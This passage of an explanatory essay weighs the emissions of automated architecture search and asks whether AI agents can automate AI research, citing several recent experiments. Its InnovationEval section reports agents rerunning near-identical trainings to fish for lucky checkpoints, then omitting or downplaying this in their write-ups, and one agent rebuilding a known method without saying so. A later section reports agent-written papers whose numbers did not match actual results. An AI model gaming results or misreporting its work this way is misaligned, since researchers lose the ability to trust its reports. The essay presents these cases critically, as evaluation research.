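Emma Strubell replied on Twitter that Google's estimates were "technically more correct" than hers, but mainly because Google had used proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. The table only partly supports this. The power draw of a TPU was not public, but carbon intensity made almost no difference, and the largest correction depended on details that the Evolved Transformer paper had published. Patterson and colleagues concede that those details were scattered over several subsections and hard to put together.

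The original paper's table of results listed the same search a second time, as about 32,600 hours on a single TPU, and left the emissions blank for lack of power data. Assuming a TPU draws as much power as one P100, those hours would produce about 4.2 tonnes of emissions even in an average data centre. Such a large gap between two rows for the same search was a reason to check whether both were based on the same model size.

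The corrected figure also changes what the paper implies about automated search, because it means that a normal research project run by people emitted more than twice as much as the automated one. Strubell and colleagues had gone through the logs of a language-processing model they developed themselves, which took 4,789 training jobs over about six months, many of them small grid searches. They estimated the project's emissions at 78,468 pounds. Fixing the mistake about candidate size and leaving the rest of their method unchanged puts the Evolved Transformer search at 33,544 pounds.

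### One search, many trainings

A search happens once, and people can then train the resulting design many times. Before Google's correction, CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019) had made the similar objection that people train a network occasionally and use it often. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues report in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that some later papers mistook the search's emissions for those from training the model it found, an overstatement by a factor of about 120,000. They say that training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kg of CO2 equivalent.

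That comparison favours the model somewhat, because the 2.4 kg assumes a data centre in Iowa and counts Google's purchases of wind power there. Without those purchases, the figure would be 14.3 kg. Energy is a fairer measure. The search used about 7,500 kilowatt-hours and one training run uses 30, so the search took as much energy as about 250 training runs. Comparing emissions instead gives a ratio of about 1,300.

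Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a search saves more energy than it uses if people train the discovered model more than a few times. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the model's size. On the translation task, the Evolved Transformer used about 10 kilowatt-hours less per training run than the standard Transformer, so it would take roughly 750 runs to recover the energy used by the search. For a large model, a single run can be enough. Google used the design for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, and estimated that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted.

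The Meena figure implies that the design cut emissions by a third, but the measured energy saving on translation was a quarter. A saving of a quarter would be 32 tonnes, still ten times the emissions from the search. The Meena figure also depends on the design's advantage carrying over to a much larger model doing a different task, which the results from Narang's team make doubtful.

### What both sides accept

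The two groups agreed on more than the argument on Twitter suggests, and Patterson and colleagues thanked Strubell for her suggestions on their 2021 paper. Both wanted researchers to publish the hardware and training time behind their results, and to count efficiency when judging a new model. Strubell and colleagues also recommended replacing grid search with random or Bayesian search to save energy, and noted that people who tuned language models rarely used either alternative.

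The 2022 paper predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if everyone adopted four practices, including using efficient chips and choosing data centres with clean power. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Strubell said that the paper did not really provide evidence for this and called it basically a public-relations exercise. The forecast is hard to score because it depends on everyone adopting the practices, but emissions from training the largest models have so far risen. Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3, while Luccioni and colleagues cite company reports of about 1,250 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3 family. The Llama 3 figure is 40 times the disputed "five cars" estimate, which was itself far too high for the search it described.

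Few developers have followed the advice to publish. In Luccioni's count, the share of notable new models whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, disclose any environmental footprint.

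## Language-model agents compared with earlier automated search

AI companies now predict that agents will do AI research themselves, a larger claim than those Google and Gartner made between 2017 and 2020. Several of those earlier claims were mostly not borne out, which is a reason to discount the new one if agents share the weaknesses of the older search methods. Some recent experiments compare agents directly with those methods, and others check agents' results closely enough to find the mistakes the older methods made.

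### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published an experiment he called autoresearch. A coding agent repeats four steps:

1. Read the script that trains a small language model, along with the results so far.
2. Change the script.
3. Train the model for five minutes.
4. Keep the change if the model predicts new text better.

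The score is the number of bits per byte,

$$\text{bpb}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each piece of text $x_t$ that actually came next, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better.

According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster. That is some evidence against the usual worry that gains found on a proxy task won't transfer, although the larger model was still fairly small. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same loop on a company model overnight and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

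Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He replied that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent is a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

Language-model agents share some methods with earlier automated search. Bayesian optimization also learns from earlier experiments, and architecture search has long scored candidates with short training runs. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* treats agents as search policies and tests them with greedy, tree-based and evolutionary strategies. Agents differ from the older methods in that they can search over any program they can write and use the language model's knowledge in each proposal. Giving an agent and an older method the same task and budget would test whether these differences help.

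### Agents against TPE and CMA-ES

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) ran that test on Karpathy's script with nine methods, giving each 24 hours of training time on one GPU and three random seeds. The older methods tuned 14 settings, such as the depth of the network and several learning rates. A program extracted these settings from the script, and people set the permitted ranges. Some agents had to choose values for the same 14 settings, while others could rewrite the whole script.

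The table shows some of the results, including extra runs with stronger language models. Centaur, which the team designed, is a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. The unmodified script scores about 0.991.

| Method | What it can change | Best score (average ± spread) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
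| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | the whole script | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

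Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents narrow the gap to the older methods but don't close it. For Opus 4.6, however, their data don't support a gap with TPE. TPE led by 0.0002, or one bit in every 5,000 bytes, and with three runs each, the uncertainty in that lead is about ten times as large.

The hybrid's lead over TPE is larger, at 0.0029, but three seeds are too few to establish it either. The p-value, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is roughly 0.15. The three CMA-ES runs show how much scores vary by chance. The best scored 0.9741, about as good as the hybrid's average, and the worst scored 0.9829.

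Some differences are large enough to trust. TPE and the Opus agent both clearly beat random search, which several architecture-search methods failed to do. The agent that could only choose values for the 14 settings did worse than random search. It made very small changes from one run to the next and hardly improved on the starting script. If agents have an advantage, it therefore seems to depend on both a strong model and the ability to edit code.

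In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes every configuration. On 30% of the runs, the language model receives that proposal, a summary of what CMA-ES has learned and the recent results, and may substitute its own choice, which it nearly always does. In one run, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. CMA-ES would have to learn such facts from scores alone.

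The language model has to stay in a minor role, because the hybrids did worse than CMA-ES alone when it handled 80% of the runs. With its share lowered to 10%, a hybrid using a model with 0.8 billion weights reached 0.9744, almost as good as the Opus hybrid, though this result comes from only two runs. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues analysed in detail, 6 of the language model's 88 proposals (7%) set a new record, compared with 18 of the 187 from CMA-ES (10%).

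The set-up favours the agents by not counting the time they spend thinking. It also puts them at a disadvantage, because they had no internet access or other tools, which Karpathy had listed among the advantages of his approach. Two members of the team, Frank Hutter and Arber Zela, have spent years developing and testing AutoML methods, but the team published its code, so others can repeat the comparison. The comparison covers only one small task and uses models from early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken.

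### Ten thousand experiments by two agents

A much larger study, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), tested whether agents explore architectures or only adjust settings. Two agents, one based on Claude Opus and one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days. The task was to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined a pretrained network that processes the video frames (the backbone), a second network that tracks changes over time, and training settings.

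The headline result is that architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores. This share is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between architectures}}{\text{total variation}}$$

and it depends heavily on how many experiments each architecture gets. When Li used ten experiments from each group, it fell to 50%.

Even a high share for architecture is weak evidence about the agents. If one backbone is much better than the rest, architecture will explain most of the variance however someone chooses the experiments. In Li's second dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 experiments drawn at random, with no agent involved.

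On the dashcam videos, all of the 100 best results used V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video. The search space as Li defines it has six backbones, so 20 random draws would include V-JEPA 2 at least once with a probability of $1-(5/6)^{20}$, or 97%. The agents spent their first ten days on backbones made for single images. They later went beyond the original design space by combining three backbones, which a search confined to that space could not have done. The best of these combinations ranked tenth.

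Li also compared the agents with 172 random configurations trained from scratch. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. But the count for the agents starts after the last bug fix, when they already had weeks of results to learn from. (These scores must come from a different measurement than the campaign's official best, which was only 0.9245.)

The bugs may be the most useful part of the study. For much of the campaign, the program ignored the agents' choice of loss function and used the same pooling method regardless of which one they requested. Another bug caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated test data. The agents could repair crashes, and 52 of their 64 attempts worked the first time, but they did not catch the silent bugs, which affected about 8,975 experiments until people found them. As people fixed four bugs in three days,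 the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245. An ordinary hyperparameter search would have missed the silent bugs too, but a careful researcher might have wondered why changing the loss function made no difference.

### ASI-Arch and AlphaEvolve

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, published in July 2025 by Yixiu Liu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes ASI-Arch, which applied agents directly to architecture search. The agents proposed changes to DeltaNet, a hand-designed, more efficient alternative to standard attention, then wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments, the team reported 106 architectures that beat the human-designed baselines. The experiments took 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 830 GPU-days, less than half of what the NASNet search used.

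Many researchers found the title overblown. The models had at most a few hundred million weights, the improvements were small, and part of each candidate's score came from a language model's rating of the design. Before anyone could call ASI-Arch's designs better than other architectures derived from DeltaNet, they would have to hold up at a larger size in independent tests, like those that Narang's and Zhao's teams ran on changes to the Transformer.

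AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has stronger results. Like AutoML-Zero, it evolves programs, but a language model writes the mutations. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. Anyone can verify this result. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and that it made one important operation in training Gemini 23% faster.

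The faster operation cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If an operation takes up a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the total falls by

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s=1.23$ and a saving of 1%, $f$ is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast component would have saved only that 5%. A 1% saving is still worth a lot to a company that trains very large models, but a large speedup in one component may barely speed up the whole.

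METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, urges caution about such examples because the contributions are hard to compare with human effort and people mostly report the successes (METR 2026). METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks at overall rates of discovery instead. By August 2026, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before, but public discoveries of optimizations had not accelerated dramatically. Companies may have found other optimizations and kept them private.

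### InnovationEval

In all of these cases, people defined the score and the agent tried to raise it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test closer to a research project. The research organization Epoch AI tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing method.

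The result is the share of the human improvement that the agent achieved,

$$\frac{s_{\text{agent}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{SDPO}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $s$ is the score each method reaches. If the baseline scored 60 and SDPO 70, for example, an agent that reached 61.5 would get 15%.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When scores were compared after similar amounts of time, it achieved 15%. The method also seems to have been a copy of earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

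Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. The same selection effect makes a random guesser look good after enough tries. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten will on average score about 0.8 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 wrote in its log that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

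Architecture search had a similar problem, since Li and Talwalkar's random search matched DARTS only with a lucky set of seeds. In both cases, the remedy is for someone to retrain the final method with new seeds and count every run. Agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because they leave a complete log. But Owen and Bye point out that having to check everything reduces the value of the agents' work.

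The training data of newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after some failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. This evidence comes from a single human paper, and SDPO may be unusually hard or easy to match.

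Two other tests of complete projects ended in a similar way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

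In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers. An automatic reviewer that saw only the text rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as an average submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People who compared the papers with the code and logs judged none of them good enough for a top venue. Reported numbers did not match the actual results in 5% of one agent's papers, 31% of another's and 77% of the third's.

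### Reasons to discount the forecasts

Many of the best results for agents still come from small proxy tasks. Karpathy's agent trained a model with about 50 million weights for five minutes at a time. Settings that work best in such short runs may not work best in long ones, and the search that produced Lion had a similar problem.

Baselines are often missing too. Anthropic reports that nine of its agents almost solved a research problem in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one. They scored 0.97 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the weak model and 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had scored 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. The gap is far too large to be noise, but the agents had 800 hours in total, and the comparison with people tuning earlier methods does not show how well a plain search over the same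 kinds of program would have done with that budget. Such a search might have been competitive, since TPE matched the Opus agent in Ferreira's results without using a language model.

People also still set the goals. Anthropic's problem had a score that a computer could calculate, and choosing such a problem is part of research. In another case, an evolutionary agent produced a machine-verified result, but State of AI, a report run by investors, says that people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the candidates and decided that the result mattered.

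### Reasons to expect a different outcome

An agent that writes code isn't confined to a search space that people defined, as architecture search was. This removes one possible cause of the older methods' modest results, but it doesn't guarantee better ones. AutoML-Zero's search space was also very wide, and nearly all the programs in it were useless. Agents have to rely on prior knowledge to find useful programs, and in InnovationEval that knowledge mostly led them back to existing methods.

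Agents are also more general. DARTS could only choose operations for a cell, while a single agent can clean data, write a training script, repair a crash and draft a report. AutoML toolkits left much of this work to people. A poor result on one of these tasks is therefore weaker evidence about the others than it was for a specialized search.

Language-model agents are also improving quickly. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. The study covers only one task and doesn't compare either group with people working without AI, but it suggests that repeating Ferreira's experiment with current models could produce a different result. Owen and Bye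 likewise expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on InnovationEval.

The companies' own figures support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both companies sell the agents they are reporting on. OpenAI's figures are a little more credible because they include unflattering results, such as a 25% success rate at writing code for running trained models.

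### Which premises the evidence tests

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, which expects substantial automation soon, sets out what one has to believe:

- AI research consists largely of work such as optimizing software and designing and testing experiments.
- Much of that work is really software engineering.
- AI models are reaching high levels of human competence.
- The companies' leaders and staff are serious about the goal and truthful about how much code AI already writes.

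Most of the evidence is about how capable agents are. They can match good automatic tuners on a small task and do a growing share of short research tasks, but they have so far failed at complete projects. Even these recent results go out of date quickly, so a trend across several models is more informative than any single failure.

InnovationEval is also relevant to whether research is mostly software engineering. If it were, an agent that had the SDPO paper should have been able to reproduce the paper's gain. The agent's failure could mean that research takes some further skill, such as knowing which negative result to ignore, but it could equally mean that the agent was not yet a good enough engineer.

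The first premise is harder for outsiders to test, because it depends on how researchers at these companies spend their time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did more of the work at many stages of research between January and August 2026, but rarely did any high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, though the researchers had more computing power as well as better agents.

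Even if every company figure is accurate, the figures measure a share of code, and writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes 40% of a project's time and agents reduce that time to nothing. The project then takes 60% as long, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. A larger speedup requires automating the rest of the work, including the choice of what to work on. Such automation has had little testing, either with the older search methods or in the experiments with agents.
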